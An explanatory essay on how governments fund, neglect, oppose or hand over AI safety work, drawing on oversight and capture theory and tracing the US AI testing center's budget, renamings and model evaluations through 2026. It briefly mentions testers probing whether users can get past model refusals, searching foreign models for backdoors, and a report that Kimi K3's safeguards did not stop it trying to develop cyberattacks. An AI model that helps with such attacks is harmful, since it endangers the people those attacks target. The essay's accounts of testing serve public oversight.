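# How governments fund, neglect, oppose or hand over AI safety, and how public attention and trust shape oversight

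## What governments fund and the four stances they take

AI safety research is scientific and technical work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Private companies build most of these systems and do much of the safety work. Governments can fund research, test the companies' systems themselves, write rules, leave the matter alone, or oppose the people who want any of this. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, counted eleven countries that had set up or promised a public institute for AI safety. Two of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's testing body (the US center), which began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI and is now CAISSI.

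Much of the research concerns alignment, or training a model to do what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained model. Others design controls that should work even if the training has gone wrong. Testing, or evaluation, involves setting a model tasks and recording what it can do, for instance whether it can break into a practice computer network or coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Testers also check whether a determined user can get past the model's refusals. They focus mostly on frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and prefer to test them before release, while the developer can still make changes.

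Researchers disagree about how much the field covers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, include work on what happens after AI systems are released, and criticize how little of it there is. Only 4% of the company papers they examined, and 6% of the university ones, dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. A narrower definition is more useful for reading government budgets. AI safety funding is money for research, testing and standards (agreed methods for measuring or managing a risk) meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most public money for AI falls outside this definition. For example, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a US government pledge in July 2026 to fund doing science with AI, made as overall federal research funding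 was due to fall.

### Who pays

AI companies fund their own safety teams. Outsiders can't see how much they spend in total, but some of the research is published. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 795 from six leading US universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for this work than any of the universities did. The companies also hold the material that much of the research needs, such as users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results, and even a generous grant doesn't give outside scientists access to it.

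Philanthropies are the second source. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of donors, gives best guesses totaling about $550 million for 2025, including $400 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025). For 2026, the expected total is nearly $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These totals are rough because some donors give through others on the list, so part of the money appears twice, and because the 2026 figure for one large donor adviser comes from doubling half a year's growth.

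Governments fund AI safety in several ways. They make grants to researchers at universities and nonprofits, as the US National Science Foundation does. They fund their own institutes, whose staff test models and draft standards. They also provide computing time, because experiments on large models need more hardware than most universities own. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, Congress provided $30 million for fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students shared computing power and data. That resource supports AI research in general, so only part of the sum could count as safety funding.

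Companies can also give governments help in kind. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their systems). The companies' contribution could be twice the government's, but only if the credits are valued at the companies' own prices.

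### How much public money there is

The estimates are rough. Fox started with Stephen McAleese's estimate that philanthropies, industry and academia spend at most $176 million a year on reducing risks from advanced AI. Fox added $100 million for all the world's government institutes, then a wide margin of error, and arrived at a ceiling of $400 million. The donors' own figures already exceed that ceiling. Growth and looser definitions probably each explain part of the gap.

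The $100 million estimate for governments has held up better. In October 2024, according to the personal website veda.ng, the think tank CSIS put most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year and the UK's at about £50 million. The international network of institutes then had ten members, which at those rates would together spend roughly $150 million a year. Adding up individual grants gives a similar figure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $159 million for the UK institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research), $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. The total is about $309 million, or roughly $90 million a year if most of it belongs to the years from 2023 to mid-2026. None of these figures is solid by itself, but $100 million to $150 million worldwide seems a fair guess for 2025.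 The 2026 figure may well be higher, since the UK Treasury announced a further £120 million for the UK institute in October.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also shows government funding overtaking philanthropy around 2023. This looks like an artifact of the method, because the log includes only grants that could be itemized. Those total about $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, while the donors' digest lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving alone in 2025. On present evidence, philanthropies still give several times as much as governments.

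Much of the difficulty in counting government spending on AI safety comes from how it is labeled. HM Treasury listed four items totaling £415 million under the heading "AI Security", including £120 million for the UK institute. The other three are the biosecurity initiative, a "National Cyber Shield" and a center that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which largely use AI as a tool against other threats. A strict count of the package is therefore £120 million, while a loose one is the full £415 million. US science agencies had a similar dispute over what counted as risk research in nanotechnology. The £120 million is also a total, so its yearly value depends on how long the Treasury takes to spend it.

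Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US center, "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording for the center's share of that money as "up to $10,000,000". US spending on AI safety that year could therefore be $10 million or less, or much more, depending on how much of NIST's other measurement work is counted.

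Writers often compare these sums with what the industry spends on building AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports planned 2026 capital spending of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These add up to about $740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The US center's $10 million is about 0.001% of the total, or what the four companies spend in seven minutes.

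The two sums aren't directly comparable. Capital spending buys data centers, chips and other equipment that should earn money for years, and it includes capacity for customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. The center's money mostly has to cover a year of work by a small staff. The comparison also sets four companies that sell worldwide against one office of one government, and the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to the number of data centers its developer builds. The companies' spending on safety would be a much better yardstick, if they published it. The gap still matters in practice, because an office with $10 million can't build a frontier model to study and has to get access to someone else's.

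### The tools of oversight

Oversight is the means by which a government learns what developers or researchers do and can make them change it. The first step is to get access. The most limited kind is the connection a paying customer uses, which, as Strauss and colleagues point out, often hides the internals that matter for safety. Deeper access can include versions of a model without its safeguards, or records of how people use it. Access can also come with conditions. University partnerships with AI companies, for example, typically give the company a say over what the researchers publish.

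A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell the government about accidents, test results or plans, for example, without being asked. Testing lets officials check what developers tell them. The UK institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The strongest tool is the power to block a model's release until a regulator agrees. Regulators have had this power over new drugs for decades. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues could find no equivalent in AI to the independent testing and compulsory disclosure that apply to medicines, cars and aircraft.

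Europe has since moved some way toward it, with the EU AI Office's powers to inspect and fine dating from 2 August 2026, according to veda.ng. The office's origins help to explain the difference. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* describes how the EU built its office out of existing bodies, with a regulatory agenda that predated public interest in generative AI, while the US and Japan started new institutes. CFG considers the European route more comprehensive but more bureaucratic and expensive. Funding and legal power don't have to go together, since a government can pay for excellent testers who have no right to see a model, or give sweeping powers to an office with too few people to use them.

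### Four stances

A government's stance is its working attitude to AI safety, and budgets, laws and appointments are better evidence of it than speeches.

Governments that neglect AI safety give it little or no money, staff or legal power. This can be deliberate. Defenders of neglect can argue that developers understand their own systems best and have every reason to avoid a disaster, and that officials who act early on a poorly understood risk may stifle something useful. Fox also points to political incentives, since policymakers have little to gain and much to lose from safety work in the short term while the public isn't paying attention.

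Conditional funding means paying for work on terms about safety, purpose, access or reporting. Supporters argue that it gets the public something definite for its money. ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, made a version of this case in April when they asked Congress for more money for NIST and the US center. They argued that public testing builds the trust that lets the industry keep growing.

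A hostile government treats AI safety work or rules as obstacles to cut, block or penalize. The best argument for this stance is that if a rival country will build the same systems regardless, rules at home make the careful country lose its lead without making anyone safer. Fox, who wants more safety funding, thinks the fear of falling behind a rival is the most important reason AI safety is unpopular with policymakers.

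Capture means steering public policy away from the public's interests and toward those of the industry it is meant to oversee. Hardly anyone defends it under that name, but people do defend bringing in industry experts, arguing that officials will write rules that don't work without them. That argument has real weight because the companies control much of the data and talent. Hiring from industry is therefore capture only if policy also shifts toward the industry's interests at the public's expense.

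| Where to look | Neglect | Conditional funding | Hostility | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | Nothing, or a token sum inside a larger account | A named sum with terms attached | A cut, a freeze or a ban on spending for the purpose | Money for the work that the companies under oversight prefer |
| Legal basis | An order that the next minister can undo | A statute or contract that spells out the terms | A law or order that forbids or overrides safety rules | Rules that companies drafted to suit themselves |
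| Access to models | Whatever developers happen to offer | A right that comes with the money or the law | Officials give up access or punish those who seek it | Developers pick the models, the timing and the limits |
| Publication of findings | Little to publish | Reports on a fixed schedule | Officials withdraw or suppress findings | Developers can edit or veto findings |
| Who is in charge | Nobody, or a stand-in | A director who answers for the terms | An opponent of the work | Someone with a stake in the companies |

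A single sign can mislead about a government's stance. In July 2026, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the US center's director was leaving after three months and that NIST's head would stand in. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. The empty post fits neglect. The lack of publications might reflect hostility, or security work that officials would rather keep quiet. Reporting to the White House could give the center more influence or less independence. Choosing between these explanations requires the other rows of the table and some history.

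One government can also hold several stances at once, because different people control different decisions. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the US center into law and authorize its funding. An authorization permits a program and suggests a sum, but the money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that starts in a different committee. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) proposes up to $15 million for the center, on condition that part of it pay for grants on the security of AI chips. It also proposes cutting the overall budget of NIST, the agency the center depends on, by $547 million, or about 30%, and asks for voluntary AI standards. The proposal amounts to conditional funding for the center and something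 closer to neglect for NIST.

The British package also mixes public money with company support. The ministers who gave the UK institute another £120 million to test AI systems also accepted up to £200 million in credits for the biosecurity lab from two companies that develop frontier models. This gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with developers whose models its own testers may have to criticize. It isn't capture, because nothing suggests that policy has shifted in those companies' favor as a result.

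## How political attention and trust affect oversight in theory

A minister who pays for tests of frontier models usually can't judge whether the testers did them well, and the testers know less about a model than the company that built it. Political scientists call the difficulty of getting experts to do what a less expert funder wants the delegation problem. Funders can respond with trust, which is willingness to rely on someone without checking, or they can check, which takes money and time that politicians would rather spend where voters will notice. How much politicians check should therefore depend partly on an issue's political salience, which is how much it matters to voters and politicians compared with other issues. People can worry about an issue without it being salient, for example if they tell a pollster that AI frightens them but vote based on the price of groceries.

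### From trust to checked assurance

Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, treated delegation as the central problem of US science policy and used two terms from insurance to describe how it goes wrong. Adverse selection means that the funder picks the wrong expert because applicants know more about their own abilities and aims. Moral hazard means that an expert who already has the money can cut corners or work on something else. Researchers have long practiced a mild form of moral hazard called "bootstrapping", holding back funds from one project to pay for another, usually more exploratory one.

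In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that the law couldn't directly control research, because researchers had to keep changing their work as they went. His premise is reasonable, but his conclusion goes too far, since an official who can't direct an experiment can still find out whether its data are real.

For about three decades after the Second World War, though, the US government more or less took Powell's view. According to Guston's essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), officials assumed that scientists would police their own honesty and that basic research would lead by itself to applications, products and social benefits. Those assumptions left little reason to pay for oversight. The arrangement survived fights over scientists' political loyalty in the 1950s and over the risks of genetic research in the 1970s.

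Congress's trust in scientists began to break down around 1980. Congressional committees were investigating cases of scientific fraud, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences, Philip Handler, assured them that scientists handled misconduct in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress soon required institutions applying for grants to have procedures for dealing with allegations. Later, pressure from Representative John Dingell led the National Institutes of Health to create an office that could oversee those investigations or run its own. Meanwhile, worries about the economy led Congress to pass laws giving universities and researchers rights to inventions they made with federal money, so that they would profit from useful results.

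Guston calls the new approach "collaborative assurance", in which government monitors researchers and gives them incentives through organizations where scientists work alongside lawyers, administrators and other nonscientists. His account explains well why the checks were introduced, but it doesn't test whether they made research more honest or more useful. Patents and royalties became evidence of productivity partly because evaluators could count them. The misconduct office had also lost its power to open original investigations by the time Guston wrote.

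Braun (2003), in *Lasting tensions in research policy-making*, describes a similar move away from "blind delegation", toward contracts and toward networks that connect researchers with the people who use their work. Conditional funding of AI safety belongs to this tradition. The analogy fits public testing institutes and university grantees, who need the government's money, but it is weaker for the companies that build frontier models, because they get most of their money elsewhere. To get something from these companies, a government needs a law, a contract they value or their goodwill.

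Even when a government controls research funding, it can have trouble settling on whether to trust researchers or monitor them. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) summarizes a game devised by the science policy scholar van der Meulen, in which a government chooses whether to trust or monitor researchers, and the researchers choose whether to do as they promised. If the researchers keep their promises, monitoring is a waste and the government does better to trust them. Once it trusts them, they can get away with doing less, which gives the government a reason to monitor. The researchers then improve, and monitoring looks like a waste again. No pair of choices is stable in a single round. Over a long relationship, the two sides can reach a stable arrangement, especially if researchers compete for the work, both sides accept peer review, or an intermediary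 such as a research council balances their interests.

If developers fix their models because they know tests are coming, a testing body will find few problems, and a finance ministry may conclude that the testing body isn't needed.

### Routine inspection and waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that what looks like neglect of oversight may be a preference for a kind that takes less effort from members of Congress. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress routinely examines what agencies are doing, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain. Members who want to be reelected should prefer fire alarms, because complainants do most of the searching and members spend their time on problems that somebody cares about. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight*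 (2016) adds that "fire-alarm" oversight "grabs headlines", while patient monitoring brings few political rewards.

Alarms work only if somebody knows there is a problem. Someone who gets harmful advice from a chatbot can complain, but hardly anyone outside a company would know that it had skipped testing whether its model helps people make viruses, and the first outsiders to notice may be the victims. Employees could raise the alarm earlier if the law protected them. Someone also has to respond to the alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene but don't remove it. Legislators must also be able to learn from what they hear. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses models to find when legislators can adapt to officials' greater expertise and when delegation amounts to giving up control.

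The original theory may also understate how much patrolling Congress does. Using new data on congressional activity, Selin and Moore (2023) concluded in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

It is harder to establish whether any of this changes what agencies do. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) studied improper payments because both parties want to reduce them and auditors can measure them. These are payments that agencies should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, and they came to $247 billion in fiscal 2022. Using data from 2000 to 2021, they compared error rates at agencies whose officials had testified about the problem with rates at agencies whose officials hadn't, allowing for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of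 them in a given year.

Rates fell after hearings by about 0.1 percentage points a year for whole agencies and 0.17 points for individual programs. Ban and Hill call the effect small, since the average program's rate was 5.9% in 2021, up from 4.0% in 2005. Their other estimates make the effect less certain. When they estimated a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, the reduction was 1.5 points, which is not small. When they used a method meant to avoid comparing agencies with ones that had already had hearings, they found no substantial effect, with a wide margin of error.

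Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, was more optimistic. Feinstein assembled over 14,000 agency "infractions" that Congress could have investigated. They came from inspectors general's reports, the Government Accountability Office's lists of management problems, and newspaper editorials, according to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s notice *Feinstein on Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. This is closer to Ban and Hill's result than it sounds, because their decline of 0.17 points a year, if it lasted five years, would remove about 14% of a 5.9% error rate. But Feinstein also found that committees tend to hold hearings when they can credibly threaten new legislation, so the same hearing might do less without a credible threat.

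Improper payments are in some ways an easy case for oversight, because members of Congress agree that they want fewer of them and don't have to argue about how to measure them. AI safety has no comparable measure. But improper payments are also a hard case, because they attract so little publicity. Only 80 of 34,419 recorded contacts between legislators and 11 agencies concerned payment problems, which is roughly what the fire-alarm theory would predict for waste that doesn't hurt any particular constituent. One committee's staff director told Ban and Hill that "things aren't prioritized without public attention". A hearing on a subject voters were following might have more effect, although neither study tests that.

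### Who decides when few people are watching

William Gormley's 1986 article *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* classified issues by technical complexity as well as salience. Politicians, journalists and citizen groups take part when an issue is salient, but complexity keeps many of them out and favors people with specialist training. Gormley named each of the four combinations after a place. Business and senior officials settle complex issues that get little notice in the "board room". Complex issues that the public cares about go to the "operating room", where politicians take an interest but still depend on experts. Simple, salient issues go to the "hearing room", which is open to nearly everyone. Simple issues that get little notice stay with junior officials at "street level".

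Rules for testing frontier models are technically complex and would get little public attention at first ("board room" politics). Public alarm can bring them attention, but the tests stay just as hard to understand ("operating room" politics). Campaigners therefore have a reason to ask for something simpler, such as a ban, which they can fight for in public without technical expertise ("hearing room" politics). Gormley's earlier book, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983), distinguished citizen groups, which should do well on technically simple issues, from "proxy advocates", officials such as a state attorney general. A government testing institute with enough expertise could act as a proxy for people who will never read an evaluation report.

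*Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies* (Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner, 2003) studied four US regulatory agencies from 1949 to 1996 and found that salience and complexity help to predict when Congress uses legislation to direct an agency. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) measured attention with Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the country, and compared the answers with laws from 1947 to 1992 that gave policymaking power to the executive. It reports that on issues people often named, Congress gave officials less discretion and set up agencies more insulated from political control.

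In Lavertu's data, long-run attention mattered, and attention at the time of the vote added little or nothing once the analysis included the long-run measure. If AI is similar, a year or two of alarm may do less to change the law than campaigners hope. But the data end before the web, and a correlation over decades can't show what an unusually sharp shock would do.

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that managers tend to get the rules they want on issues the public ignores, and that they do so more through lobbying skill and legislators' deference than through campaign donations. The last chapter concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter a great deal to workers and managers but seldom interest voters, and compared them with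 executive pay, which draws more public attention. The cases fit the theory but don't quite isolate salience, because executive pay is also much easier to understand than takeover law. Part of the difference could therefore be due to complexity in Gormley's sense.

Later events complicated the theory that business tends to lose when an issue attracts public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Swiss business lost referendums on immigration and executive pay, as the theory would suggest, but helped to defeat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. The tax also attracted public attention, but business won because it was united and newspapers repeated its argument. In Hungary, the government punished foreign banks but left its deals with German carmakers alone. Public attention gives opponents of business a chance to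 win, but the outcome depends on press coverage and on how badly the government needs a particular firm.

Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, add that an issue's salience isn't fixed, because people create it. This makes it hard to treat public attention as an outside force on AI policy. Companies and campaigners both try to influence it, and an oversight body can influence it too by publishing an alarming test result.

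### How to tell whether an industry has captured its overseers

The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* made the strongest form of the case that industries control their regulators, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors can bring a few firms large profits while costing each consumer only a few dollars, so the firms organize but consumers don't. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers relied more on trucks and where trucks threatened railroads less.

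Such a pattern could have an innocent explanation. A legislature that simply wanted crops to reach market might also allow heavier trucks in farming states. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* sets a higher standard for proving capture than evidence that an industry got what it liked. An accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

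Suppose a former AI company executive joins a government, which then drops a plan for compulsory testing. The appointment creates an opportunity for industry influence, and the timing is suspicious. To prove regulatory capture, a critic would still need evidence such as draft rules that match a company's proposal and records of who asked for the change, along with reasons to think that compulsory testing would have served the public better. Those reasons may be the hardest part to establish, because someone who believes that losing a technological race is the greater danger will say that dropping the plan was in the public interest, and documents can't resolve that disagreement.

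The test can also miss influence where intent is difficult to prove. Culpepper's legislators defer to business because they think it knows best, and in the same Carpenter and Moss volume James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook through status and social ties. Groups other than industry can also capture a public body. Braun and Guston write that research councils seemed to serve scientists' interests after the war and politicians' interests later. An agency can also start with conflicting duties, like the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

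Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes a policy less useful but still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the policy. If a testing body is weakly captured and goes too easy on a few developers, it may need new rules about access and publication. Closing it would please the developers and leave the public with no tests.

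### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how these pieces could fit together. The numbers are invented. A politician gains *v* from funding a program and trusts it to succeed with probability *t*. If it fails, the politician loses *s*, which grows with public attention because more people notice. Inspection costs *c* and prevents a share *d* of failures. The expected values are:

- unchecked funding: *v* − (1 − *t*)*s*
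- inspected funding: *v* − *c* − (1 − *t*)*s*(1 − *d*)
- no funding: 0

The table keeps *c* at 1 and *d* at 0.5.

| *v* | *t* | *s* | Unchecked | Inspected | No funding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | Fund without checks |
| 8 | 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Fund and inspect |
| 8 | 0.5 | 40 | −12 | −3 | 0 | End the program |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | Fund nothing |

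When trust is high and attention is low, inspection isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if attention rises, even if trust stays the same. If trust then falls to 0.5, inspection isn't enough to keep the program going. In the last row, the politician trusts the program but gains almost nothing from it, which is one way neglect can arise.

Inspection is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it prevents, or *c* < *d*(1 − *t*)*s*. With *v* at 8 and *s* at 40, the politician should fund without checks if trust is above 0.95, inspect if it is between 0.65 and 0.95, and end the program if it is below 0.65. Without the option to inspect, the cutoff for ending it would be 0.8. So between 0.65 and 0.8 the program survives only because the politician can inspect it, which gives researchers some reason to want inspectors even if they resent them. At *t* = 0.7, for example, unchecked funding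 is worth −4 and inspected funding is worth 1.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Alarm about AI makes failure worse for the politician, but it also raises the value of being seen to fund a safety body. In the third row, any *v* above 11 would make inspected funding better than ending the program. A politician who distrusts AI companies might see more value in paying independent testers, while one who distrusts the testers would see less. The score for doing nothing should also be below zero if voters would blame a politician who closed the testing office a year before a disaster.

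Trust can also change. Moreno argues in *The Rise and Unraveling of America's Science Pact* that after the COVID-19 pandemic US politicians felt embarrassed at having relied on scientists, though Moreno thinks the charge that science failed is wildly unfair. Inspection can lower trust for a time. Ban and Hill found that measured error rates rose in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies were looking harder, and a politician who expected quick improvement might take that as a reason to give up. Ray's *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) found in a simulation that raising reviewers' pay during a political crisis could also make the public trust the funder less, because the payment looked like a bribe. That result depends on assumptions Ray has yet to check against data, but it suggests that *v*, *t* and *c* may not change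 independently.

Finally, a politician can want to end a program without distrusting it. Some will think safety rules give a foreign rival an advantage, and others will oppose the program because a company they depend on dislikes it or because the other party created it. In the model, *v* is then negative, and better inspection won't change the politician's decision.

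## The US center for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in London in November 2023, during the week of the first international summit on AI safety. President Joe Biden had just signed an executive order that gave NIST new work on testing AI, and the Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST. Congress had not authorized the institute or set aside money for it, so NIST started it with borrowed staff and funds from existing programs. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, and its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had worked on AI at NIST.

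Creating the institute without legislation was quick. Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills in 2024 to put it into law, but neither bill passed, so an institute that needed legislation might still not exist. But when one commerce secretary creates a body, the next can rename or redirect it without a vote.

### Three names and two missions

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since its guidance was voluntary and companies chose whether to let it test their models. Lutnick nevertheless said in the Department of Commerce announcement, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The larger change was in the institute's purpose. Under Biden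 it had set out to advance the science of AI safety, while the new center was to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI.

Much of the original institute's work survived. According to the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which also concerned the institute. The page lists newer tasks too, such as looking for backdoors in rival countries' models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, of which only the fourth, the secure deployment of American AI, is close to the institute's purpose in 2023. The first two were spreading AI through the US economy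 and helping American AI win users in other countries, the third was competition with China, and the fifth was protecting American AI from adversaries.

The center's latest name follows from an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission is nearly word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This second renaming is therefore evidence of little beyond the president's preferred vocabulary, whereas the first is decent evidence of the government's stance.

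### The budget

Congress first specified a dollar amount for the institute in March 2024, in the statement accompanying that year's spending law. Later amounts are easy to confuse because some are appropriations, one is a request and one is only an authorization.

| Fiscal year | Amount for the center | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Congress's statement on the spending law |
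| 2025 | No new figure | Congress extended the previous year's funding |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress's statement on the spending law |
| 2027 | $27 million | The administration's request |
| 2027 | Up to $15 million | House Appropriations Committee report |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | House authorization bill |

The 2026 wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes sets a maximum for spending on the center but no minimum, so NIST could have spent much less and still complied. NIST seems to have used the full amount allowed, because its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the center's existing base as $11 million.

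Money wasn't the only constraint. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. The federal hiring freeze that year probably explains some of the shortfall. These figures cover NIST's whole AI program, not just the center, but they suggest that a larger appropriation would have taken time to produce more testing.

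The 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by 54%, from $1.85 billion to $854 million, or by about 28% without the one-off projects that members of Congress add. AI is the only program in the request that would grow, and all of the growth would go to the center, which is hard to reconcile with simple neglect. Of the additional $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST planned 34 new posts, including evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking, with a top salary of $169,279, far less than AI companies pay such people.

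NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, the center would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027 and five by 2029.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, put the requested increase at $28 million, while the formal submission put it at $27 million. The figures seem to differ because the slides measure the increase from what Congress enacted for 2026, while the submission measures it from a base that NIST had already adjusted for inflation.

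The House committee's $15 million would raise the center's budget by half, but it is $12 million less than the administration requested. The money would also come out of a smaller total for NIST's laboratory programs. Gates and Szakal show the House giving those programs $725.4 million, slightly less than even the administration requested, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats say that is $119 million below the 2026 level. The center relies on the laboratories for expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, so it could lose some of their help, which would offset part of its own budget increase.

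The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year started. Its accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the fields in which research at NIST and other agencies should strengthen American competitiveness, the same justification the administration gives. Neither committee's text provides money until both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it.

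### The bill to put the center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill became law, a future secretary couldn't abolish the center without Congress, but could still neglect it.

Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the duties it gave the center. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Both times, he said that nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but worried that a fight over it could hurt the bill's chances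 later. Appropriators had offered $15 million and would not have had to provide $100 million even if the bill had authorized it.

As of early December 2026, the bill isn't law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A second route, which may be harder, is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a much broader draft that includes a section on the center. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which gives members who would vote for a testing center good reason to hesitate.

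### What the center tested, and on whose terms

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the UK institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. The testing was voluntary, so the companies could have turned it down, and the institutes had no power to delay a release, whatever they found.

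The center's agreements with American developers are still voluntary. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cites reports that the center removed documentation about these agreements. Without it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the center sees models without their safeguards, or whether developers can edit its reports.

The center can test many Chinese models without their developers' agreement because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. It assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release on June 16. In July, the center and the UK institute reported that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. These reports gave American businesses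 useful warnings about products they might adopt. They were also the easiest to publish, because DeepSeek had no access to withdraw, whereas an American developer might respond to a harsh report by denying the center access to its next model.

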